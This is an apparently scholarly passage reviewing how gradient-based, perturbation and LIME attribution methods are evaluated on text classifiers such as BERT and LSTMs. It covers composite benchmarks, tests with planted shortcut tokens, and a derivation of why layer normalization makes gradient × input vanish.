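| Good score | .90 | .60 | .45 | .35 | .30 | .25 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | 33 |
| Random score | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .30 | .25 | .20 | 57 |

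A good score ranks the important tokens near the top, so F1 falls quickly and the area is small. Unlike comprehensiveness, AUC-TP changes only when a predicted label changes. In a two-class task, a fall in the predicted class's probability from .99 to .55 would not affect it.

The paper's formula takes the area of the *drop* in F1, for which higher would be better, but the caption of the results table says that lower is better. The published numbers are therefore most likely areas under F1 itself, as in the example. This doesn't affect comparisons of scores within one model, but it does affect comparisons between models, because a model that starts with a lower F1 tends to have a smaller area whichever importance score is used. Atanasova and colleagues report that the CNN had the best faithfulness for most methods and suggest that this is due to its simple architecture. On e-SNLI, the product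 norm's area was 31.6 for the CNN and 37.1 for BERT. Subtracting these from the models' starting F1 (76.8 and 89.2 on the same scale) gives drops of about 45 for the CNN and 52 for BERT. By the paper's formula, BERT would have better faithfulness than the CNN for all nine scores on this dataset.

### The composite scores

Each composite score in the paper's main results table is the average of all five properties, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. These are the composite scores for BERT on e-SNLI, with the values of four of the properties before rescaling. A lower confidence error is better.

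| Score | Composite | Human agreement | Confidence error | Rationale consistency | Dataset consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .809 | .465 | .068 | .519 | .372 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | .796 | .624 | .078 | .311 | .399 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | .782 | .615 | .078 | .297 | .404 |
| Saliency, L2 | .781 | .615 | .078 | .297 | .027 |
| Saliency, mean | .772 | .614 | .078 | .356 | .378 |
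| Occlusion | .523 | .537 | .074 | .215 | .215 |
| Shapley value sampling | .479 | .511 | .071 | .310 | .285 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | .468 | .340 | .080 | .064 | .400 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .364 | .356 | .079 | −.102 | .319 |
| Random | .201 | .297 | .087 | −.004 | .047 |

(The .027 for Saliency with L2 is probably a misprint. Guided backpropagation with L2 has .404 and is otherwise almost identical, and a real difference of that size would have separated their composites by more than .001.)

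The aggregation rule mattered more than the choice of gradient method. Switching from the mean to L2 raised InputXGradient's score from .364 to .796, moving it from the bottom of the table to just below LIME. In all nine combinations of task and architecture, a gradient method had the best or second-best composite score, and the paper concludes that gradient-based explanations perform best.

However, a composite that includes human agreement cannot support a conclusion about faithfulness, since a faithful score loses points for highlighting a word like "Kolstad". The LSTM's results show that human agreement can depend little on what a model has learned. On film reviews, the L2 norm of the gradient had an agreement of .108 for trained LSTMs and .106 for untrained ones, compared with .079 for random scores. On e-SNLI, the figures were .502 for trained, .410 for untrained and .297 for random.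 An LSTM's gradients probably vary with a word's position even before training, and people's highlights are also spread unevenly over a text.

Components other than human agreement also distort the composite. LIME came first on e-SNLI despite agreeing with people less than the norms did, because it had the lowest confidence error and the highest rationale consistency. The clearest case is the CNN on tweets, where LIME also had the best composite (.681) but the worst AUC-TP of all nine scores.

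### Faithfulness alone

The appendix gives AUC-TP separately. These are the results for BERT, where lower is better:

| Score | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, L2 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Saliency, mean | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 |
| Saliency, L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53.4 | 67.7 | 57.6 |
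| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| InputXGradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The ranking is mostly the same on e-SNLI, except that LIME drops from first place to fifth. The four scores at the top of the table can't be ranked against each other, because their differences are smaller than the variation between models trained from different seeds. But in all nine combinations of task and architecture, each of these four had a lower AUC-TP than LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and the other two means.

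The appendix has a single random row for all three architectures. In the film-review column, no score for BERT is appreciably better than that row, but this doesn't show that the scores were no better than random for BERT.

On film reviews, the random row varies by only 1.9 points between seeds, while BERT's rows vary by 6 to 14 and the LSTM's by 2 to 5, so the row may well come from the LSTM. The mean of guided backpropagation, which should be close to a random order for reasons given below, had an area of 67.7. If random masking also gives BERT an area in the high sixties, the norms did find important words in the reviews. In the e-SNLI column, random scores and Shapley value sampling have the same average and standard deviation to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

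The poor results for occlusion are harder to explain. AUC-TP measures something close to what occlusion measures, and occlusion ranked first when Arras, Osman and colleagues removed words from film-review sentences. Here it did about as well as random for BERT on e-SNLI. Its signed scores should also have helped, because masking the words that support the correct label first leaves the contrary words in place, which should produce errors sooner. Occlusion replaced tokens with "the value zero" while the faithfulness test used a mask token, but this difference seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

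DeYoung and colleagues also found the opposite order for LIME, which beat the simple gradient on both of their removal measures. Their measures tracked probability instead of F1, but this study's results for perturbation methods still deserve less trust than its comparison between means and norms, which used the same gradients throughout.

### Smoothing or cancellation

Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that taking the mean worked badly for InputXGradient and guided backpropagation because each average includes so many values that it "smooths out any differences in the values", whereas L2 amplifies large ones. A simpler explanation is that positive and negative values cancel in the mean.

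Human agreement and AUC-TP depend only on the ranking, which cancellation in the sum can change, as with "dull" in the three-word example. Dividing the sum by 768 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the number of values can't be the problem by itself.

Across all nine combinations of task and architecture, the mean and L2 versions of Saliency never differed by more than .001 in human agreement or 0.6 points in AUC-TP, whereas L2 improved InputXGradient's AUC-TP by between 7.5 and 28.6 points. Saliency's mean also averages 768 values for BERT, so if smoothing were what harmed the mean, it should have harmed Saliency as much as the other methods.

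Cancellation explains this if the study's version of Saliency took absolute values, as Captum's does by default. The paper does not name the library used to compute its scores, so Captum's default doesn't prove that the study took absolute values.

The results for guided backpropagation provide the missing evidence. BERT uses a smooth function called GELU where older networks use ReLU, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the ordinary gradient. Consistent with this, Saliency and guided backpropagation with L2 had the same human agreement (.615), AUC-TP (38.01) and rationale consistency (.297) on e-SNLI. The means of identical gradients should also match unless one method discarded the signs, yet the AUC-TP was 37.98 for the mean of Saliency and 53.43 for the mean of guided backpropagation. Captum's Saliency discards the signs by default, while its guided backpropagation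 keeps them, so running both with the defaults would produce this pattern.

This amounts to a controlled comparison, though Atanasova and colleagues probably didn't intend one. Both means average the same 768 numbers per token and differ only in whether they keep the signs. The signed mean should rank tokens little better than a random order would, because the signs of the embedding entries are arbitrary. The mean of the absolute values does as well as the L2 norm.

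The two methods also had nearly identical L2 results for the CNN, which does contain ReLUs. According to Captum's documentation, its guided backpropagation misses any ReLU that a program calls as a function instead of defining as a module. This may have happened in the study. If so, the study tested only two kinds of gradient score, and the good results for guided backpropagation with L2 are not independent support for norms.

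In InputXGradient, however, positive and negative products are supposed to offset each other, because their sum estimates what the whole token contributed. Taking the L2 norm instead stops this offsetting and also moves tokens with strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The study did not test the absolute value of gradient × input, which would have made only the second change, so we can't tell from its results which change produced the improvement.

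The signs did carry information in the CNN. Gradient × input predicted the CNN's confidence more accurately than any other score on film reviews and tweets. Its average error was .071 on film reviews and .090 on tweets, compared with .130 and .114 for the product norm. This agrees with the CNN's results on hybrid Yelp documents. For BERT, the two scores had nearly the same error on all three tasks.

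### Later evidence on the same split

Later experiments with other tests have found the same difference between gradient × input and norms in BERT. In the agreement test by Arras, Puri and colleagues, the norm identified the subject far more often. Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of translated sentences also favoured the L2 version of InputXGradient over its mean. Neither experiment measured the same five properties or used the same three tasks, so they support the result for BERT but don't confirm the composite scores.

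The split may not extend to newer models, since gradient × input did somewhat better than the norm on Llama 3.2 in the agreement test. Atanasova and colleagues published their code, so others could run their benchmark on such models and add integrated gradients. A rerun would need a separate random baseline for each model, and it should report AUC-TP as a drop from the model's starting F1.

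## Shortcut words planted in the training data

Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient norms did well for BERT, but nobody knows which words their models used. Bastings and colleagues trained models for which they knew this. They had in mind a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a few words that shouldn't decide the label, and who looks at the top of each ranking to find out which words they are.

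### Three rules and two checks

Bastings and colleagues tested three rules, which they call shortcuts, and used new tokens that appear nowhere in the original data:

| Rule | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | the text contains #0 | the text contains #1 |
| Token in context | the text contains #0 and a context token | the text contains #1 and the context token |
| Ordered pair | #0 comes before #1 | #1 comes before #0 |

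The two-token rules imitate the ratings in film reviews. A "3" means little by itself, but "3 out of 10" shows that the review is negative, and the order of the words matters.

They made each planted text in four steps:

1. Pick a text at random from the dataset.
2. Pick one of the two labels at random.
3. Insert the tokens that the rule requires for that label at random positions. Two tokens are never more than 50 tokens apart.
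4. Replace the original label with the new one.

The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger. Because the new label doesn't depend on what the text says, a glowing review can have a "negative" label, and the planted tokens are the only reliable clue to it. For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also received one of the two tokens but kept their original labels. These texts teach the model that one token alone doesn't indicate the label.

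The datasets were SST2 (about 20 tokens per sentence), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and a collection of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. Combining the three datasets with three rules gave nine versions of the data, each used to train one BERT-base model and one bidirectional LSTM.

The models passed both checks. Every model trained on planted data classified at least 99.7% of planted test texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Planting lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points.

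For the token-in-context rule, the reported accuracies don't show whether the model uses the context token. Every text in the planted test set contains that token, so a model that used only #0 and #1 would also get 100%. The ordinary texts with one inserted token should discourage this, but if a model did ignore the context token, a faithful method would rank that token low and the test would count the low ranking as a mistake.

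### Precision and rank

If *k* is the number of planted tokens in a text (one or two), precision is the share of the top *k* places that they occupy, averaged over the texts in the test set *D*:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\text{number of planted tokens in the top } k}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks #0 first and #1 seventh, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 7. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

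Importance scores with similar precision can have different mean ranks. For the LSTM on token pairs in toxic comments, the L2 norm had a precision of .56 and a mean rank of 13, while the signed mean had a precision of .60 and a mean rank of 21. The signed mean placed one of the two tokens near the top about as often as the L2 norm did, but ranked the other token lower.

### Results for BERT

These precision values use the logit as the output. Integrated gradients use 100 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 copies in which the unknown-word token replaces the hidden words.

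| Score | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm | .99 | .99 | 1.0 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.0 |
| LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.0 | .59 | .78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 | .69 | .50 | .47 |
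| Integrated gradients, zeros | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| Gradient × input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| Signed mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 | .41 | .45 | .44 |

The gradient norms ranked the planted tokens almost perfectly, with a mean rank of 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs on every dataset. So even where precision fell to .87, the missing token was usually just below the top two. LIME did as well on single tokens but worse on pairs, with a mean rank of 97 on IMDB with the context rule. If LIME always found at least one of the two tokens, then in almost half the reviews it ranked the other around 200th, where a developer reading only the top of the list would miss it.

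Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm over more complex methods for BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label. Their results were very similar when the new label of the planted texts always contradicted the original one.

Part of the norm's lead comes from how the test defines success. A planted token counts as found only if it ranks near the top, and a norm puts every influential token there, whatever the direction of its effect. A signed score can give the planted token a large value with the wrong sign, which puts it near the bottom. Gradient × input seems to have done this on SST2, where it ranked the planted token first in 29% of sentences but the mean rank was 17. The token's average rank in the other 71% must therefore have been about 24, which is at or near the end of sentences this short. The same calculation for single tokens in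 IMDB gives an average rank of about 257 when the token wasn't first, again close to the end. The absolute value of gradient × input might have found these tokens, but the experiment didn't include it.

### Results for the LSTM

The methods ranked quite differently for the LSTM. LIME has the same settings as before, and the random row shows what an uninformative score would achieve.

| Score | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
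|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.0 | .76 | .92 | 1.0 | .35 | .81 | 1.0 | .68 | .88 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 1.0 | .72 | .83 | .99 | .67 | .80 | 1.0 | .95 | .95 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown word | 1.0 | .87 | .71 | 1.0 | .71 | .79 | 1.0 | .71 | .78 |
| LIME | 1.0 | .84 | .85 | 1.0 | .66 | .80 | 1.0 | .85 | .66 |
| L2 norm | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.0 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
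| Signed mean | .28 | .23 | .28 | .25 | .27 | .20 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
| Random | .06 | .10 | .10 | .00 | .01 | .01 | .03 | .07 | .06 |

On pairs, the norm's precision was close to .5 throughout, as it would be if the norm usually found one token and missed the other. On single tokens in toxic comments, its precision was only .37, but its mean rank was 2, so it often ranked the planted token just behind another word. Gradient × input found the planted token every time in the single-token case, consistent with its good results for recurrent networks on hybrid documents.

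The single-token results were a poor predictor of the results on pairs. On IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 1.0 on single tokens but .35 with the context rule, where its mean rank of 212 was worse than the 161 for random scores. The gap in the checks makes the .35 harder to interpret. On toxic comments, the best version of LIME reached .96 with the context rule, so the LSTM trained on that dataset evidently used the context token. On IMDB, no method got above .73 at any setting, which may be partly because the LSTM didn't fully rely on the context token. But this can't explain why gradient × input did only half as well as integrated gradients on the same model.

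Bastings and colleagues suggest that norms work better for BERT because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and may make the gradient less noisy. They did not test this explanation.

### Baseline, steps, output and samples

The settings of a method mattered almost as much as the choice of method. This table averages the nine precision values for BERT:

| Method and settings | Average precision |
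|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm, logit or probability | .98 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 100 copies | .68 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 1,000 copies | .82 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | .83 |
| LIME, mask token, 3,000 copies | .78 |
| LIME, deletion, 3,000 copies | .76 |
| Integrated gradients, mask, logit, 100 steps | .65 |
| Integrated gradients, mask, logit, 1,000 steps | .66 |
| Integrated gradients, mask, probability, 100 steps | .43 |
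| Integrated gradients, mask, probability, 1,000 steps | .46 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros, any output or number of steps | .44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding, logit | .36 |
| Integrated gradients, padding, probability | .27 |

Changing the baseline from zeros to the mask token raised the precision of integrated gradients from .29 to .71 for single tokens in SST2 and from .59 to .99 in IMDB. The change made no difference in SST2 with the context rule. Padding had the best result in one case (.81 for single tokens in SST2, with the probability) and some of the worst elsewhere, so someone who tested only one version of the data could have chosen it. For the LSTM, no baseline was consistently best. Zeros were well ahead on pairs in toxic comments, while the unknown-word token was ahead in SST2 with the context rule.

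Extra steps helped only when the output was the probability, the baseline was the mask and the rule involved a context token. In that case, using 1,000 steps instead of 100 raised precision from .37 to .48 on SST2 and from .34 to .47 on IMDB. This is probably because these classifiers give planted texts probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid is then flat along most of the path, so the average depends on a short stretch where the probability changes, and 100 steps may put too few points there. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this problem without extra computation.

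For LIME, going from 100 copies to 1,000 mattered most for longer texts and for pairs. The unknown-word token worked better than the mask token in most cases. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's training inputs for the classification task include the unknown-word token but never the mask token. The same argument could apply to integrated gradients, but they did not try the unknown-word baseline for BERT. Mariotti and colleagues later tried it on DistilBERT, and it was the best of their five baselines.

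With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient × input for BERT in all nine cases, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. The next section explains why. For the LSTM, the two methods differed, for example .67 against .35 on IMDB with the context rule. A user who runs 1,000 steps on BERT from a zero baseline computes 1,000 gradients to get the same result as one.

Researchers still use a baseline of zero vectors. *DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to rely less on shortcuts, identifies the shortcut words by integrated gradients of the probability from this baseline. It scores each token by the L2 norm of its values instead of their sum. The norm at least prevents an influential token from ranking at the bottom because its score is negative. Bastings and colleagues tested only the sum, so their results don't show how well the norm works with this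 baseline.

### Why the signed mean is right about two times in five

For BERT, the signed mean's precision is between .34 and .46 in all nine cases, for both logits and probabilities. This is a little under half the norm's precision but far higher than a random order's, which almost never puts the planted token first in an IMDB review.

One possible explanation, inferred from the published numbers and not reported in the paper, is that the planted token's signed mean is usually the furthest from zero, but its sign is effectively random in each text. The token would then rank first in about half the texts and last in the other half, so its precision would be about half the norm's and its mean rank about half the length of the text. With a pair of planted tokens, at least one would rank near the bottom in three texts out of four, so the mean rank would be about three-quarters of the length.

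This can be checked, because the mean ranks for single tokens and for pairs should then imply the same average length for each dataset:

| Dataset | Mean rank, single | Implied length | Mean rank, pairs | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 12–13 | 24–26 | 21 | 28 |
| IMDB | 132–134 | 264–268 | 203–206 | 271–275 |
| Toxicity | 43–48 | 86–96 | 70–74 | 93–99 |

The two estimates are close for all three datasets. They are also plausible as lengths, because a mean rank can't exceed the average length, and the largest mean ranks for any BERT score are 24, 243 and 92.

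The sign could be arbitrary because of layer normalization, an operation that shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BERT applies it to the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before the first layer. Adding the same number to every entry of a vector doesn't change the result of layer normalization, since the operation subtracts the mean. But the effect of adding the same small number to every entry is exactly what the signed mean measures, so it must be zero. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) proves this formally. If *y* is the normalized vector, *H* its number of entries and σ the standard deviation before normalization, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by

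$$W = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{yy^{\top}}{H} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}}{H}\right)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Every column of *W* adds up to zero, and so do the entries of any gradient that has passed through it.

If Bastings and colleagues differentiated with respect to the vectors before this normalization, the true signed mean was zero for every token, and their rankings reflect rounding errors. Those errors would tend to be largest for the planted token, because it has the largest gradient, and their signs would be random.

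Two details of the results fit this explanation. First, BERT's precision is nearly the same in all nine cases. If the sign depended on the trained model, it would probably favour the planted token in some models and count against it in others. This may have happened with the LSTM, which has no layer normalization and whose precision ranges from .20 to .60. Second, the signed mean's results for BERT differ slightly between logits and probabilities. These differences should not exist in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors would produce them. For the LSTM, the signed mean's results are the same for both outputs.

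The paper doesn't state whether the gradients were taken before or after the normalization. If they were taken after it, the signed mean would still be a poor score because the signs of the embedding entries are arbitrary, but it would be harder to explain why it was equally poor in all nine models.

### "Dragon" and "lizard"

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted ordinary words instead of invented tokens. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST2. They then fine-tuned BERT and counted how often each method ranked the planted word first. The gradient ranked it first in 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

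They had averaged each token's signed derivatives and cited Atanasova and colleagues as evidence that averaging is effective. The mean that did well in that study was almost certainly the mean of *absolute* derivatives, while the signed means did badly for BERT. The ambiguous word "mean" therefore seems to have led them to adopt a rule that the study's results count against.

Bastings and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to this averaging, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Their own signed mean found single planted tokens 41 to 43% of the time in SST2, more than three times as often. Averaging also can't have harmed integrated gradients, because the mean of their entries ranks tokens in the same order as the usual sum.

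A difference in how the words were planted may explain more of the gap. "Dragon" always matched the review's real sentiment, so a model could often predict the right label without it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no test of how much their model depended on the planted words. If the model relied partly on "superb", a faithful method could rank "superb" above "dragon", which would count as an error in the experiment.

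They also tested for a shortcut that nobody had planted. They chose 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numerical rating and confirmed that the rating affected BERT's predictions by changing it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones, which reversed 38% of them. The gradient's top five tokens included a number from 1 to 10 in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients' top five did in 78%. These figures are much higher than for "dragon", but the criterion was looser, and a rating such as "7/10" contains two numbers, either of which could count.

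As a remedy, they proposed looking at training examples as well. For each test review, they found the training reviews whose BERT representations were most and least similar to its own, and trained a simple word-count classifier to tell the two groups apart. The word with the greatest weight was the planted one 99% of the time. In a study, nine graduate students identified 32% of planted shortcuts from integrated gradients and 47% when they saw highlighted words in influential training reviews.

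### How far the results reach

Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. The norm's advantage over gradient × input in BERT is still reliable, since it appeared in nine separately trained models and was at least .40 in each. Differences of a few points, such as those between LIME's settings, are less certain. All three tasks use English text and have two classes.

The planted tokens are also easier to find than most natural cues. Each one is a single vocabulary entry, so there are no word pieces to join, and the rule linking the tokens to the label has no exceptions. A model that bases its label on one or two tokens probably has large gradients at those tokens and small ones elsewhere. The test does not measure how well a method ranks the words of an ordinary review, where many words each contribute a little.

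It also doesn't measure false alarms. A score that always ranked unfamiliar tokens first, regardless of how the model used them, would get a perfect result. The ordinary texts with one inserted token could have served as a control, since a lone #0 shouldn't affect the label under a two-token rule. However, the paper doesn't report how the methods ranked the token in those texts. A norm might well rank it highly, because the model could be very sensitive at that position even if the token contributes nothing.

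Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did include such a control in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an autoregressive model, on two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews. In a small share of the training texts, they replaced the actors' names with one name used only in positive reviews and another used only in negative ones. The resulting shortcut strongly affected the model's predictions but did not always determine them. When 0.3% of the training texts contained one of the two names, inserting the "negative" name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

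They then took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name. A good method should score the planted name clearly higher. They used absolute values to allow for differences in sign. Since names consist of several tokens, they tried both the sum and the maximum of the token scores, and the choice made only a small difference.

Eshuijs and colleagues found that integrated gradients separated planted names from random ones less well than LIME did, at every planting frequency they tried. The planted name outscored the random one about as often with LIME as with their new method, head-based token attribution, but the new method left a wider gap between the scores. It selects the attention heads (the units that move information between token positions) that push the output towards one label, and scores each token by what those heads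 read from it. This takes one forward pass and no gradients. They developed the method by studying how GPT-2 handled planted names, so a test on planted names favours it. They did not test gradient norms, so it is unknown whether the best score for BERT would also have done well on GPT-2.

Perturbation methods also did well in *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that compares five attribution methods on two versions of a fine-tuned language model called TriggerLLM. Occlusion and Shapley value sampling performed best on both versions. Methods that fit a linear model, such as LIME, did worse, which the paper attributes to the non-linear behaviour of the model and the data. Shapley value sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so its results are based on only 100 samples.

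## Why gradient × input breaks down in transformers

In the planted-word tests on BERT, gradient × input did far worse than a gradient norm, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros did exactly as badly. Layer normalization probably explains both results.

### What layer normalization does

Layer normalization shifts and rescales a vector *z* as follows:

$$y_i = \frac{z_i - \text{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z) + \epsilon}}$$

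The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. (A learned scale and shift follow, which don't affect the argument.)

The vector *z* = (1, 3, 3, 9) has a mean of 4, and subtracting the mean gives (−3, −1, −1, 5). Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 3, gives (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Doubling the vector to (2, 6, 6, 18) doubles both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is the same. Apart from the effect of ε, the rest of the network receives no information about the original vector's length.

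### Why the dot product vanishes

Let $z_t$ be the vector that enters the first normalization for token *t*. Multiplying it by any positive number *c* leaves the logit unchanged:

$$s(c\,z_t) = s(z_t)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to *c* and setting *c* = 1 gives

$$z_t \cdot \nabla s(z_t) = 0$$

The left-hand side is gradient × input for $z_t$. The score is therefore zero for every token, no matter how much the classifier relies on it. Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking a vector slightly, which is zero here.

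Suppose the logit is 5.4 times the last normalized entry in the example, so it equals 9. The gradient with respect to *z* is (0.3, −0.2, −0.2, 0.1), and its dot product with *z* is 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.

BERT normalizes the sum of three vectors, $z_t = e_t + r_t$, where $e_t$ is the word embedding and $r_t$ is the position embedding plus the segment embedding. A program may attribute the prediction to the word embedding alone. Since $e_t$ affects the output only through the sum, its gradient is the same as that of $z_t$, and so

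$$e_t \cdot \nabla s = -\,r_t \cdot \nabla s$$

If the word's embedding is *e* = (2, 1, 0, 4) and its position and segment contribute *r* = (−1, 2, 3, 5), then *e* scores 0.8 and *r* scores −0.8. The word's score is just the negative of the score for its position and segment.

Such a score still carries some information, because a token with a large gradient tends to get a score far from zero. But the sign depends on the angle between the gradient and a vector unrelated to the word's meaning. An influential word can therefore end up at either end of the ranking, as the planted token seems to have done in SST2. The same problem may have contributed to the chance-level results for gradient × input on texts that mix classes, since those experiments used BERT and DistilBERT.

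Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros don't help if the path scales the whole sum. At the point α*z* on the path, the gradient is

$$\nabla s(\alpha z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla s(z)$$

Halving the vector doubles the gradient but doesn't change its direction. Averaging over *m* evenly spaced steps multiplies the original gradient by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. This factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the gradient × input ranking. This holds for both logits and probabilities, because both are constant along the path.

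The output changes only very close to zero, where ε is no longer negligible. Evenly spaced steps miss this region, so the scores would fail a completeness check.

### How well this fits the planted-word results

Bastings and colleagues report that the two methods match but don't explain why. For BERT, the methods' mean ranks agree as closely as their precision values, never differing by more than one place. The methods do differ for the LSTM, which has no layer normalization. The derivation also explains why BERT's results changed when the baseline was the mask token. A path from the mask embedding to the word's embedding changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so the gradients along the path don't all point the same way.

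One important detail is missing. Bastings and colleagues describe the attributed vector as the embedding of the input token, and don't say whether it includes the position and segment parts. This matters because the derivation predicts different things in the two cases:

- If the vector was the whole sum, the two rankings should match. But the exact scores are then zero, so the published rankings must come from the small remainder that ε leaves and from rounding errors. The remainder would give both methods the same ranking, whereas rounding errors might not.
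- If the vector was the word embedding alone, with position and segment held fixed, gradient × input would give nonzero scores. The path would then run through α*e* + *r*, which isn't a rescaling, so there would be no reason for integrated gradients to match so closely.

A program that scaled the whole sum but multiplied the gradient by the word embedding alone would give nonzero scores and an exact match, though it would be an unusual way to write the program. The match suggests that the path scaled the whole sum, but it may be slightly less exact than it looks, because the paper combines the results for 100 and 1,000 steps into one row and reports that they can differ by up to 3%. The models are public, so someone could settle the question by computing the scores both ways.

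### Why a norm escapes

The derivation shows that the gradient is perpendicular to $z_t$, but it doesn't limit the gradient's L2 norm. In the example, the norm is 0.42 even though the gradient's dot product with *z* is zero. The norm is large when changing the direction of a token's vector would strongly affect the output.

Taking the L2 norm of the products also avoids this cancellation. The four products, 0.3, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.9, add up to zero but have an L2 norm of 1.27. This is probably part of why InputXGradient did so much better for BERT with an L2 norm than with a mean in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues. Taking the absolute value of the whole sum would not help, because the result would still be zero.

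Layer normalization distorts the gradient norm in a different way. Doubling the length of one token's vector would halve the norm of its gradient but leave the prediction and the norm of gradient × input unchanged.

The exact cancellation applies to models like BERT that normalize the input vector itself. GPT-2 and Llama normalize a copy of the vector before each layer, then add the layer's output to the original. Shrinking a token's embedding in these models makes it smaller relative to what later layers add, so gradient × input need not be zero, but every normalization inside the network still interferes with the score.

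### Treating the normalization factor as a constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, arrived at the same problem from a requirement they call conservation. It is a layer-by-layer form of completeness: starting from the model's output, each layer should pass on the total score it receives from the layer above. Write $R(z_i) = z_i\,\partial s/\partial z_i$ for the score that gradient × input gives to one entry. They prove that layer normalization passes on

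$$\sum_i R(z_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(z) + \epsilon}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 9 and ε = 0.00001, only about a millionth of the total gets through. In the example, the normalized vector has a total score of 9, and *z* receives about 0.00001. (The paper describes the mean and variance as taken over a channel across tokens, while transformers take them over the entries of each token's vector. The proof works either way.)

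Attention also breaks conservation. An attention head computes its weights from the same tokens it combines, so a token affects the output both directly and through the weights. Gradient × input counts both effects, and the total is off by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary with the token vectors, so some heads may count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

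Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights and layer normalization's divisor as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient × input as usual. In PyTorch this takes a few calls to `detach()`, and the model's predictions don't change.

In the example, holding the standard deviation at 3 changes the gradient to (−0.45, −0.45, −0.45, 1.35). The word embedding now scores 4.05, and the position and segment parts together score 4.95. These scores add up to 9, the value of the logit.

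Ali and colleagues tested the method on seven text-classification datasets. The first test replaces every token with the unknown-word token, then restores the original tokens from highest score to lowest. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The second test removes tokens in order of absolute score, smallest first, and measures the squared change in the logits. Lower is better, because removing unimportant tokens should barely change them.

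| Score | Restoring: IMDB | Restoring: SST-2 | Restoring: hateful tweets | Removing: IMDB | Removing: SST-2 | Removing: hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .673 | .664 | .640 | 2.16 | 3.97 | 9.12 |
| Gradient × input | .920 | .847 | .772 | 0.87 | 2.10 | 6.69 |
| Attention weights constant | .911 | .855 | .797 | 0.77 | 2.02 | 6.43 |
| Normalization factor constant | .935 | .907 | .829 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 5.02 |
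| Both constant | .939 | .908 | .838 | 0.65 | 1.56 | 4.88 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all seven datasets in both tests. Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule, as the theory predicts. The attention rule alone made gradient × input slightly worse in the restoring test on IMDB.

Unmodified gradient × input did much better than random here, which is surprising if its exact scores in BERT are zero. The likely reason is that these experiments used the vectors that enter the first layer. In BERT, those vectors have already passed through the first normalization, so the exact cancellation doesn't apply to them.

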